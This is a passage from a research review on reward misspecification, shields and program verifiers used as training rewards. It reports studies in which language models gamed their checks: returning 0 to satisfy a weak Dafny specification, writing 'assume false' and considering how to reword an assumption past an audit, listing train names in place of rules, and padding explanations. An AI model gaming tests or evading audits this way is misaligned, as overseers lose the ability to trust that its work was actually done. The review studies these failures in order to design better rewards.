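| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

Fading the shield out works because the agent starts to experience the consequences of its unsafe choices while the shield still blocks most of those choices. By then the agent also knows how to reach the goal, so it has a good alternative to the unsafe choices. Even switching the shield off suddenly led to fewer violations than training without one, which suggests that an early shield has some lasting benefit.

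But these results depend on the reward. In several of the grid worlds, the penalty for a violation was as large as the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent encounters a large penalty as the shield is faded out. If the reward included no penalty for the hazard, as with the scratched floor, fading out the shield would only expose the agent to the advantages of route B.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines the agent's network to explain why removing a mask can be so damaging. The masks mostly ruled out pointless actions, such as trying to descend where there are no stairs, rather than dangerous ones. In Craftax, a survival game, an agent trained with a mask scored 45.6 with it and −0.9 without it. The network represented states where an action was allowed in nearly the same way as states where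 it was forbidden, because training had never required it to tell them apart.

As a remedy, Zabounidis and colleagues also trained the network to predict which actions the mask would allow. The agent then scored 43.2 when it used its own predictions in place of the mask. The agent can therefore learn the rule behind a shield, but only if it is trained to. It learns the designer's rule, so its predictions will not account for a hazard that the designer left out of the mask.

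Research published since then has mostly taken one of two approaches. The first is to keep the shield permanently. In *FAITH* (2026), the task reward contains no safety term, and the agent learns about safety only through the filter's effect on what happens. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides by their filter, and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. This design is reasonable for a hazard that the filter covers, but a fault in the filter leaves the system with little protection because the agent has no separate habit of caution.

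The second approach is to make the agent itself safer. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates training steps that improve performance with steps that correct unsafe behavior. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains agents with a filter and then runs them without it. In one group of agents, the only versions that collided in the training scenes were the two that had not learned to imitate the filter. So imitation can work, even though Hamilton and colleagues got poor results with recorded corrections.

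### What a language model already knows

The agents in these experiments learned their tasks from scratch. A language model has already had *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict a very large amount of text, including accident reports, safety manuals and accounts of people deleting the wrong files. It may avoid scratching a floor, or back up a database before changing it, without being told to. For a language model, the four-cell table describes what further training adds to these habits.

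An unregistered hazard is less worrying for such an agent in one respect. If the reward doesn't register the hazard, training doesn't teach caution, but it doesn't penalize caution either unless caution costs something. Some training methods make this easy to calculate, because they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy under this combined objective satisfies

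> odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / β)

Suppose a pretrained model would choose the harmless route A 95% of the time, odds of 19 to 1. If both routes earned the same reward, training would leave those odds unchanged. If B's reward is higher by 1, the result depends on the penalty weight β. The model still chooses A about 87% of the time with β = 1, but only 26% of the time with β = 0.25. With no penalty, it ends up always choosing B, like the robot that had no information about floors.

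So training is most likely to erode precautions that take time or effort. Choosing the safer of two equally quick commands doesn't slow the agent down. Making a backup, reading a file before overwriting it or asking the user for permission all take extra steps, and a reward for finishing quickly will discourage them. A shield can add to the problem, as at the blind corner. If a monitor catches every destructive command without penalizing the agent, checking commands beforehand takes effort but earns no extra reward.

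Caution can also disappear by accident, because a network uses the same parameters in many situations. Zabounidis and colleagues found that when Craftax agents trained without a mask learned not to try descending where there were no stairs, they also became less likely to descend where there were stairs. That probability fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 before the agents had much chance to learn that descending was useful. A language model might similarly learn to stop asking for permission on routine tasks, where asking only wastes time, and then fail to ask before doing something irreversible. This extrapolates from small game-playing networks, and a language model's richer representations may keep the two situations separate. But the Craftax result means that a zero in the formula for one action doesn't guarantee that training won't change related behavior.

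A model can also keep its knowledge of a hazard but stop acting on it. Training on rewards changes what the model chooses to do, but a model that always takes route B might still be able to explain why scratching floors is bad. Giving the model the same tasks before and after training, and counting the side effects that the reward leaves out, is therefore a better test than asking it about the hazard. Varying how much extra work it takes to avoid those side effects would show how much caution the model has kept, and how much extra work leads it to give that caution up.

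## The argument that optimization moves harm to what is unchecked

The delivery robot that scratched floors took the damaging route on half its trips at the start of training and on nearly all of them by the end, so training roughly doubled the damage. This is *displacement*, in which pressure to do well on checked properties makes an unchecked harm worse than it would otherwise have been. Leaving a harm unchecked doesn't always lead to displacement. If both routes had earned the same reward, the robot would have kept scratching the floor on half its trips.

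Several economists and AI researchers have argued that displacement is the normal result of maximizing an incomplete score. The argument has four premises:

1. People value many attributes of an outcome.
2. The score covers only some of them.
3. The attributes compete for limited resources, such as time, money or computation.
4. The agent is good at finding ways to raise its score.

If all four are true, the agent eventually runs out of ways to raise the score without taking resources from attributes that the score leaves out.

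### Teachers and contractors

The argument comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a controversy over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

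Holmstrom and Milgrom proved an extreme version of this for a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor can divide his time freely between the two and finds an hour of either equally demanding. He enjoys working up to a point, so he will put in some hours for a fixed wage, and he will divide them as the homeowner wishes because he has no preference of his own.

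Now the homeowner adds a small bonus for finishing on time. Any hour spent on detail could go towards earning the bonus instead, so the contractor spends none on detail. The best contract therefore has no bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it.

### Why unscored attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled the same problem for an AI agent in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world *s* is a list of *L* attributes, *s*₁ to *s*_L, and people's utility *U*(*s*) rises with each attribute. A cost function *C*(*s*) also rises with each attribute, and a state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent maximizes a score that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. All these functions are continuous,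 meaning that they have no sudden jumps.

Their Theorem 1 states that if the agent settles on a state that maximizes the score, every unscored attribute is at its minimum in that state.

- Suppose the agent has settled on a state where an unscored attribute *k* is still above its minimum.
- Lower *k* slightly. The score ignores *k*, so it stays the same. The cost falls, because it depends on every attribute.
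- Spend the savings on a scored attribute. Since *C* is continuous, a small enough increase keeps the total cost within the limit.
- The new state is possible and has a higher score, so the agent had not maximized the score after all.

The proof does not depend on how much people care about *k*. The agent would give up something very valuable for a tiny gain in score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The score covers only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below 0, the best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20. But the score is highest at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). Moving there from the best state raises the score from 10 to 14.1 and cuts utility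 from 20 to 14.1.

Optimization can also help before it does harm. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement:

| State | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the score and the total value rise together, which would encourage a developer to continue. The last step adds only 1% to the score but uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being.

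### How large the loss can be

Under Theorem 1, people can still end up better off than they started. From (2, 2, 2, 2), the same optimization raises total value from 8 to 14.1, even though it eliminates diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be as large as you like. For every number *u*, take the set of states that are affordable and have a utility of at least *u*:

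> {*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

The condition is that this set is always *compact*, meaning it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. By the theorem, the condition holds exactly when, for any incomplete score and any *u*, maximizing the score eventually pushes utility down to *u* or below, provided that an unscored attribute can fall far enough.

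The harm depends heavily on how low the unscored attribute can fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Utility is *x* + *y*, the limit on resources is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and the score covers only happiness. If neither attribute can fall below 0, the agent ends up at about (4.25, 0), which is worse than a starting point of (3, 3) but better than one of (2, 2). If beauty can fall as low as −100, happiness rises only from 4.25 to 4.32, and total utility drops to about −96.

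So it is worth asking how much harm each hazard could do if the agent ignored it completely. Scratches would at worst require a new floor, but a wrong drug dose can kill a patient.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although optimization can do plenty of damage in those cases too. He proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which requires that some unscored attribute is currently above its minimum and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. By Theorem 1, maximizing the score then leaves people worse off than they are now. The state (5, 5, 5, 5) meets this condition because the total can't exceed 17.3 without any community well-being. Actual Balance seems more useful than compactness because a developer can ask, for one attribute at a time, whether gains elsewhere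 could ever make up for losing it.

### An agent that cares a little

The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is indifferent to everything outside its score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow it to care somewhat. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. If people give quality *i* a weight of *w*ᵢ and the score gives it *r*ᵢ, the agent behaves as if its own weight were

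> λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for a scored quality, and (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for an unscored one

The *alignment gap* λ runs from 0, where the agent weights each quality as people do, to 1, where it optimizes only the score. The *distortion index* of a quality is the agent's weight divided by people's weight. Every unscored quality has an index of 1 − λ, lower than any scored quality's. Wang and Huang prove that an unscored quality never gets more effort than it would under the ideal division, and usually gets less.

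Take two qualities that people value equally, each with a weight of 1. Effort *e* on either one produces √*e*, and the total effort is 1. The score covers only one of them, also with a weight of 1, and the alignment gap is 0.8. The agent then maximizes √*e*₁ + 0.2√*e*₂. The best split is in proportion to the squares of the weights, or 1 to 0.04, so the unscored quality gets 3.8% of the effort instead of 50%. Total value falls from 1.41 to 1.18. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

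| Alignment gap | Effort on the unscored quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.414 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 1.406 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.342 |
| 0.8 | 3.8% | 1.177 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.000 |

A small gap lowers the total value very little. Even at 0.5, where the agent gives the unscored quality less than half of what it should, the total value is only about 5% below the best. An agent that already has some concern for what the score leaves out, as a pretrained language model may, can therefore do much better than Theorem 1 suggests. But λ is fixed in the model, while training on the score can erode that concern.

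Because the total effort is fixed, whether a quality gets too much or too little depends on how its distortion index compares with those of the other qualities. Wang and Huang instead compare the index with 1, interpreting a higher value as too much effort and a lower value as too little. In this example, the scored quality has an index of exactly 1 but gets 96% of the effort. If the score gave it a weight of 0.9, its index would be 0.92 and it would still get 95%.

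### Whether the attributes compete

The third premise is more restrictive than it looks. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, lowering any attribute frees resources that can raise any other, but many real attributes don't trade off this way. For example, removing the print statement from the version of Max that printed patients' doses to a log makes the program faster and also protects privacy, so rewarding speed would help privacy too.

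In other cases, the incorrect program is no easier to write than the correct one, so a reward for verified programs doesn't favor it. The version of Max that returned the sum of two doses is an example.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, work on one task can make another easier. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, the case for rewarding test scores becomes stronger. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a randomized experiment in India that paid bonuses to teachers whose students improved in math and language. Students in the bonus schools did better on both conceptual and mechanical questions, and also in subjects that carried no bonus.

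Muralidharan (2011) reported that students who had spent five years in schools with individual teacher bonuses scored 0.54 standard deviations higher in math and 0.35 higher in language than students in ordinary schools. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are.) They also scored 0.52 higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies, subjects for which teachers earned no bonus.

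One possible explanation is that better readers learn more science, which would make the subjects complements. Another is that the teachers had effort to spare and could do more of everything. Either would be an exception to the third premise. The predicted loss did not appear in the subjects that were easiest to neglect, though opponents of test-based pay might correctly reply that even these tests don't measure curiosity.

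Whether qualities conflict can also depend on the details of the reward. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models only for satisfying constraints that a program checked, and the quality of the models' answers fell. With an amended reward, the models satisfied more constraints with no loss of quality on average.

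### How effective the optimizer is

Theorem 1 describes the end state of optimization, which a weak optimizer may never reach. Neth points out that the theorem also does not indicate how long optimization takes to reach that state.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) focus on how capability affects the danger posed by an agent with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle even to write a change that anyone accepted, so it could do little damage.

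Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting capability by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes. Likewise, in the recommendation example, an optimizer that got only as far as (5, 5, 5, 5) would have done exactly what people wanted. Good results from weaker agents are therefore poor evidence about stronger ones trained on the same score.

### A verdict instead of a score

The theorems are about scores that an agent maximizes, but a formal checker returns only pass or fail. Suppose the specification for the recommendation system requires revenue and engagement of at least 5 each. Then (5, 5, 5, 5) passes, and an agent that only has to pass gains nothing by taking more from diversity and well-being. It has no reason to protect them either, so if it avoids unnecessary effort, it may stop at (5, 5, 0, 0). The requirement did not force this neglect, since there were enough resources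 for all four.

A stricter specification can force a loss. If revenue and engagement must both reach 7, the total value can't exceed 16, however much weight the agent gives the other two.

In practice a checker often works alongside a score. Suppose the agent maximizes engagement while a shield keeps revenue at 5 or more. The agent ends at (5, 8.66, 0, 0), with a total value of 13.7. Without the shield it would end at (0, 10, 0, 0), with a total of 10, so the shield limits the harm that comes from maximizing the score.

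But a shield can also redirect harm. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route that earns 12 and doesn't scratch the floor, but makes it bump into a door. If the reward doesn't register the collision, the robot will learn to take this route. A shield that forbids collisions then sends it back to route B, where it scratches the floor on every trip. The building's owner benefits only if the collisions cost more than the scratches.

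Each verdict is only pass or fail, but if a developer uses it as a training reward, it becomes a score again, because training increases the share of attempts that pass. For example, Dafny's tutorial defines the Fibonacci numbers with a very slow function, and a program can satisfy the specification by calling that function. A fast program needs a loop and a proof about the loop, so attempts at it will probably fail more often. Training would then favor the slow program, and speed, which the verifier doesn't check, would get worse.

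### Whether coverage shrinks to nothing

Wang and Huang also claim that the share of qualities that are scored tends to zero as an agent gets more tools. They count at least one quality for each tool, plus one for each pair of tools that can interact, since two tools can work separately and still go wrong together. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. Evaluating each quality takes resources, and Wang and Huang assume that evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs. If every pair interacts and evaluators have the resources to score five qualities per tool, they cover 50 of 55 qualities for an agent with 10 tools, but only 500 of 5,050 for an agent with 100.

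The arithmetic is correct, but it counts qualities without measuring the harm in them. If nearly all the danger comes from 40 pairs of tools, evaluators can cover that much of it by checking those 40. The pairs may be hard to find, but the proof doesn't address that.

Wang and Huang also assume that each quality takes separate effort to check, but one general property can cover every pair. ChainCaps does this for leaks of confidential data by applying the same rule to whatever tools the agent combines. Formal checkers are well suited to such properties. Wang and Huang say that formal verification might technically cover every quality, though they consider this unrealistic for general AI.

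They also argue that one overall score could not solve the problem, because one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. They confuse the number of scores with the number of qualities that affect them. In their own model, a single score that weighted every quality as people do would lead to the ideal division of effort, though such a score is difficult to find. Their claim can still be tested, and they suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring whether the unscored qualities get worse.

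### Valuing everything in the wrong proportions

Adding every missing attribute to the score would remove the second premise but might not remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that value every attribute people value but trade them off differently. A state is *efficient* if improving any attribute would mean lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that when the attributes can't grow without limit, any efficient state is the favorite of some such agent. So if an efficient state is terrible for people, an agent could value everything people value and still aim for that state.

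Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how it weighs the two, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction from them.

In the recommendation example, an agent might give revenue a weight of 100 and the other three attributes a weight of 1 each. It would end up at about (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a total value of 10.3. That is worse than the 14.1 from ignoring two attributes altogether.

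Smaller errors are much less serious. If the agent gives revenue and engagement their correct weight of 1 and the other two attributes 0.5, it ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), for a total of 19.0 out of a maximum of 20. So adding a rough weight for a missing attribute can recover most of the loss. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that harmful trade-offs exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

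### Updating the objective repeatedly

The theorems about incomplete scores assume that the score never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do much better by replacing it as the world changes. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the gain in utility from spending a little more on it:

> sensitivity of *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

In the recommendation example this is 1/(2*s*ᵢ), so the scarcest attribute is the most worth improving. At regular intervals, people choose a new score that covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps all the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state, assuming that the cost and utility functions have suitable shapes. For example, starting from (8, 4, 4, 2):

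| Attributes in the score | Resulting state | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | (8, 4, 4, 2) | 18 |
| Revenue and well-being | (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83) | 19.7 |
| Revenue and engagement | (5, 5, 4, 5.83) | 19.8 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

The score never covers more than two attributes at a time, but the agent reaches the state that a fixed two-attribute score would have moved it away from.

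The assumptions are demanding. The agent must leave unscored attributes alone, which penalties on side effects are also meant to achieve, and it must accept each new score. People must know the sensitivity of every attribute, and Neth objects that if they could measure all that, they would hardly need an incomplete score.

Neth suggests a more modest version, in which people only have to notice whether things are getting better or worse. They stop the agent when things get worse, then look for a better score. This may not reach the best state, and it can still fail if the harm appears late or people blame it on something else.

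Adding a property to a specification after each accident is a version of the same remedy. It is reasonable for scratched floors, because someone will notice the first scratch and the owner can repair it. It works much less well for a leaked encryption key, because the first leak can do all the damage and may go unnoticed.

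## What models learn when a program verifier is the reward

The theorems about incomplete scores describe an idealized agent. Several groups have trained real language models using the verdicts of program verifiers as the reward, and some of the models learned to pass verification without doing the task. A model can do this by altering the specification, exploiting a fault in the verifier, or specification hacking.

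A model can satisfy an inadequate specification without altering it, alter the specification, or exploit a fault in the verifier. Only the first, called specification hacking, is a coverage gap, and its remedy is a better specification. Comparing the specification with the original reveals alterations, while a fault in the verifier needs repair. For example, in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) found that some Lean proofs from a trained prover compiled and passed the standard scan for unfinished steps, although they relied on an unproved placeholder.

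Faults can be easy to find when the checker is an ordinary program. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) deliberately wrote buggy reward checkers, none of them formal. One marked a math answer as correct if the first number anywhere in the response was right. It accepted 83% of wrong answers, and a search that received only the reward found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. Ray planted the bugs, so these rates are weak evidence about the checkers that developers actually use.

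### A model that learned to return zero

Tan gives the most detailed account of specification hacking against a formal checker. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 618 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Another 265 tasks were held back for evaluation. Each task had a description in English, a Dafny specification and an empty method to fill in. Tan switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior, so only the reward shaped what the model learned.

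The average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, then fell to 0.539 by the end of training. The reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752 by then, which suggests some overfitting. The run took about 200,000 calls to Dafny.

A program that compiled but failed to verify still earned 0.1, so these average rewards can overstate the share of programs that verified. An average of 0.581 means that between 53.4% and 58.1% verified, depending on how many of the failed programs compiled. Even the lower figure is a large improvement on a model that had verified at most 2.2%.

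Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out tasks that the training software had logged. One was a puzzle about packing cowbells. Leaving out a condition on valid inputs, the model's answer was:

```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, so the model returned 0 for every input. Dafny correctly accepted this, and Tan's filter for tampering did not flag it because the model had not changed the specification.

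Training favors this shortcut because it passes verification more reliably than a real solution does. Training would favor the slow Fibonacci program for the same reason.

In another logged task, the model had to write a program to compute a farm's area after some land was removed. The specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the postcondition required the result to equal the helper's value. The model called the helper. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, but it is quite different from the cowbell case because the program correctly returns the farm's area. The shortcut matters only because the task was supposed to teach the model to work out the formula itself.

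The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only five logged tasks out of 265, which is enough to show that specification hacking happened but not how much of the 0.581 came from it. Tan describes the reading as diagnostic rather than exhaustive. The logged answers also became shorter and more alike as training went on, as one would expect if the model was settling on ways to hack the specification, but good programs can also be short.

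### Removing the bad tasks

Tan next tried to remove the tasks that encouraged these shortcuts. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each task from 0 to 3 on how well the specification matched the English description, how much of the answer it gave away and how difficult the task was. Tan used these ratings to filter a wider pool of 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept 1,149. The filter kept 29% of the APPS tasks and 58% of the tasks from other sources, so the first run, which used APPS, had drawn on an unusually poor source.

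The same kind of training went much worse on the filtered tasks:

| Average held-out reward | Before training | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |

The last figure, 9.7%, is an average reward, although Tan's abstract calls it a verified pass rate. A model that compiled 97% of its programs and verified none would get the same score.

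The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 could have causes other than less hacking. The filter also removed easy tasks, and the harder mix that remained could account for the whole drop. In addition, the mix of sources changed, and Tan switched to a different output format. A better test of how much reward came from hacking would be to compare how the model from the first run scores on APPS tasks that passed the filter and on equally difficult ones that failed it.

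Removing easy tasks also makes it harder to learn anything. Tan's training method compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when they all get the same reward. If each attempt verifies with probability *p* and the reward is simply pass or fail, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

> 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

This is over 99% when *p* is 50%, but only 15% when *p* is 2%. A weak specification gives a beginner a task it can succeed at, though it may be the wrong task.

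In a later experiment, Tan gave a 30B model up to four attempts at each filtered task and showed it Dafny's error messages between attempts. The share of held-out tasks that the model verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 32.5%, then ended at 31.1%. Tan changed too many things at once to attribute the gain to the error messages, and the model rarely made good use of them. Of 320 logged evaluation runs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt and only 3 after a failure. When the first attempt failed during training, the model later submitted an empty or nearly empty program about half the time.

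Filtering doesn't help if the model writes the specification itself, because it can write "ensures true", a postcondition that every program satisfies. *SpecRL* (2026) describes training a model to write specifications, with a reward of zero for statements like this. Without that rule, an empty specification that verifies could score higher than a serious one that doesn't. The rule is aimed at vacuous statements, not weak ones such as "the result is not negative". Excluding weak statements requires a way to grade how much program behavior a specification leaves unconstrained.

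### Making tampering unprofitable

Ma and colleagues designed their reward so that a model would never gain by altering the specification. It starts from Ω, a weighted average of the share of proof obligations that the program satisfies. When the model has to write both the code and the proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety conditions 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. For example, a program that proves one of two postconditions and the only termination condition gets

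> Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6

The environment counts the obligations before the model starts, so the model can't improve its score by adding easy ones. An audit then compares the specification with the original and looks for statements that the model has assumed without proof. The final score is

> *s* = Ω − 1 (if the audit fails) − 3 (if the model assumed something it had to prove) + 2 (if the program verifies honestly)

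This produces a clear ranking:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A verified program with the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program that verifies only because the specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A program that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

In one logged episode, the model submitted a practically empty program. Dafny accepted it because there was nothing left to prove. The audit found that the specification was missing, and the score was 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. On its next turn, the model restored the program, added a genuine loop invariant and scored 3.

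In another episode, the specification was wrong, so no honest program could have verified. It required a method to find a whole number whose square lies strictly between *x* and *y*, given only that *y* − *x* is more than 2, but no such number exists when *x* is 4 and *y* is 8. The model worked this out and then wrote "assume false", from which Dafny can prove anything. The program verified but scored −3. According to Ma and colleagues, the model then considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the audit.

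The penalties worked. On DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit at the start of training, depending on the size of the model. For the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, the rate fell almost to zero. That model also learned to write verified programs. Its success rate on held-out tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for training with a simple pass-or-fail reward. (These are the best results from each run, which Ma and colleagues selected using the held-out tasks, so they are probably a little flattering.)

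Part of the improvement came from a *proof specialist*, a second model trained only to write proof annotations. The specialist rewrote the annotations in each submission, and the agent received the higher of the two scores. Without the specialist, the best result was 88.7%.

Like any comparison with a trusted copy, the audit can't detect specification hacking. The cowbell program would earn the full 3 points. In these tasks, the specification is the only statement of what the program is for, so to do more than it requires, a model would have to guess what the specification's author intended.

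### A proof about a model of the patch

DafnyBench consists mostly of small programs. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tried to bring formal verification to real software. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects, each with the developers' fix and tests that a correct fix should pass. In one report, the plotting library matplotlib was cutting off parts of some histograms. The formal specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, an enormous box would pass.

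Verifying all the code that such a fix depends on would be impractical. Ma, Mikek and colleagues instead had AI agents write a small program that models the changed code. The agents replaced each existing function that the changed code calls with an axiom about what that function does. The verifier checked the small program against the specification, but it did not check the *patch*, the change to the project's source files.

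The verifier checks the proof, but a working fix also requires that the specification capture what the report asks for, that the axioms be true of the real functions, and that the small program behave like the patch. For the reference solutions, the team tested the axioms on the real functions and compared each small program with the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs. They acknowledge that these tests are evidence and not a proof.

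Ma and colleagues trained their 35B model on 391 of these tasks. With the specialist's help, its rate of writing verified programs for the other 109 tasks rose from 56.3% to 100%. They then required a patch as well, which they graded with tests the model couldn't see. At best, 88.1% of the programs passed verification and 72.5% of the patches passed the tests.

Those two figures come from different points in training. In the evaluation with the best patches, 95 of the 109 programs verified and 79 patches passed, so for at least 16 reports the model proved its program correct but failed to fix the software. The reward allowed this because it scored the program and the patch separately, using the best submission for each.

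In a training run without the proof specialist, the share of verified programs rose from 84.4% to a best of 89.9%, but the rise was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). The trend in successful patches was indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.67). With the specialist, both rates rose significantly. Since there was only one run in each condition, this is weak evidence that the model trained without the specialist got better at proofs but not at repairs.

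The tests are an imperfect measure of a patch too. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original 500 reports without a specification or a verifier, 85.0% of its patches passed the hidden tests. An AI auditor then searched for inputs on which each patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. Only 58.2% of all the patches passed the tests and showed no such difference. Almost a third of the patches that passed the tests therefore behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input, although a difference isn't always a mistake.

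Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of patches that passed the tests to about 95%. Asking it to write its own specification brought no clear improvement. When the model had only the report and the source code, 56% of its specifications passed an audit, averaged over three verifiers. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the behavior that the report required. These coverage gaps were mostly missing properties, where the model described some functions correctly and left others out.

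Preconditions and postconditions also cannot describe some code changes at all. When the team applied its method to 266 larger tasks, 22 failed under every verifier for this reason. Most of those patches only renamed or moved code, but some changed side effects, which many hazards involve.

### The same behavior with other checkers

Studies with other kinds of checker give stronger evidence that weak checks cause these shortcuts, because their designs isolate the effect of the check. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles about toy trains. Each puzzle describes every train's cars and whether it goes east, and the model has to find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested the rule only on the trains in the puzzle, so it was not a formal check in the sense used here.

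Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of looking for a rule, and the checker accepted the list. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car and checked the same answer again. The renaming makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, which their developers had trained with automatically checked rewards, took this shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini's shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as the researchers let it reason for longer. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles.

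These models differ in many ways besides their training, so the comparison can't establish the cause. To isolate it, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model with different checkers. The copy whose checker used the original names increasingly learned to pass without finding a rule, while the copy whose checker used new names almost never took this shortcut. This is the clearest evidence that changing what a checker accepts changes what a model learns. However, it comes from one type of puzzle, and the better checker worked because the researchers already knew which shortcut to block.

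*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the true quality of every answer can be measured. The models explained the decisions of an access-control program that allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the type of tool. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can check them all to determine exactly which features matter to each decision. The reference checker is therefore formal in this report's sense, and the researchers trained the models with rewards from deliberately weakened versions of it.

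One weakened reward asked only whether the features in the explanation were enough to settle the decision. If three features settle it, then those three plus five irrelevant ones also settle it, so padding costs nothing. The model learned to pad. Its reward reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The true score combines *precision*, the share of the cited features that matter, with *recall*, the share of the needed features that the model cited:

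> score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an explanation cites eight features when only three matter, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.55 before any other deductions. Citing only those three would score 1.

This is a small but real case of displacement. The reward correctly measured the intended property, but the quality it left out became worse than before training. Two runs with the exact reward instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871. In ten further runs with the weakened reward, the model always ended with a lower true score than a comparable model trained on the exact reward, by varying amounts.

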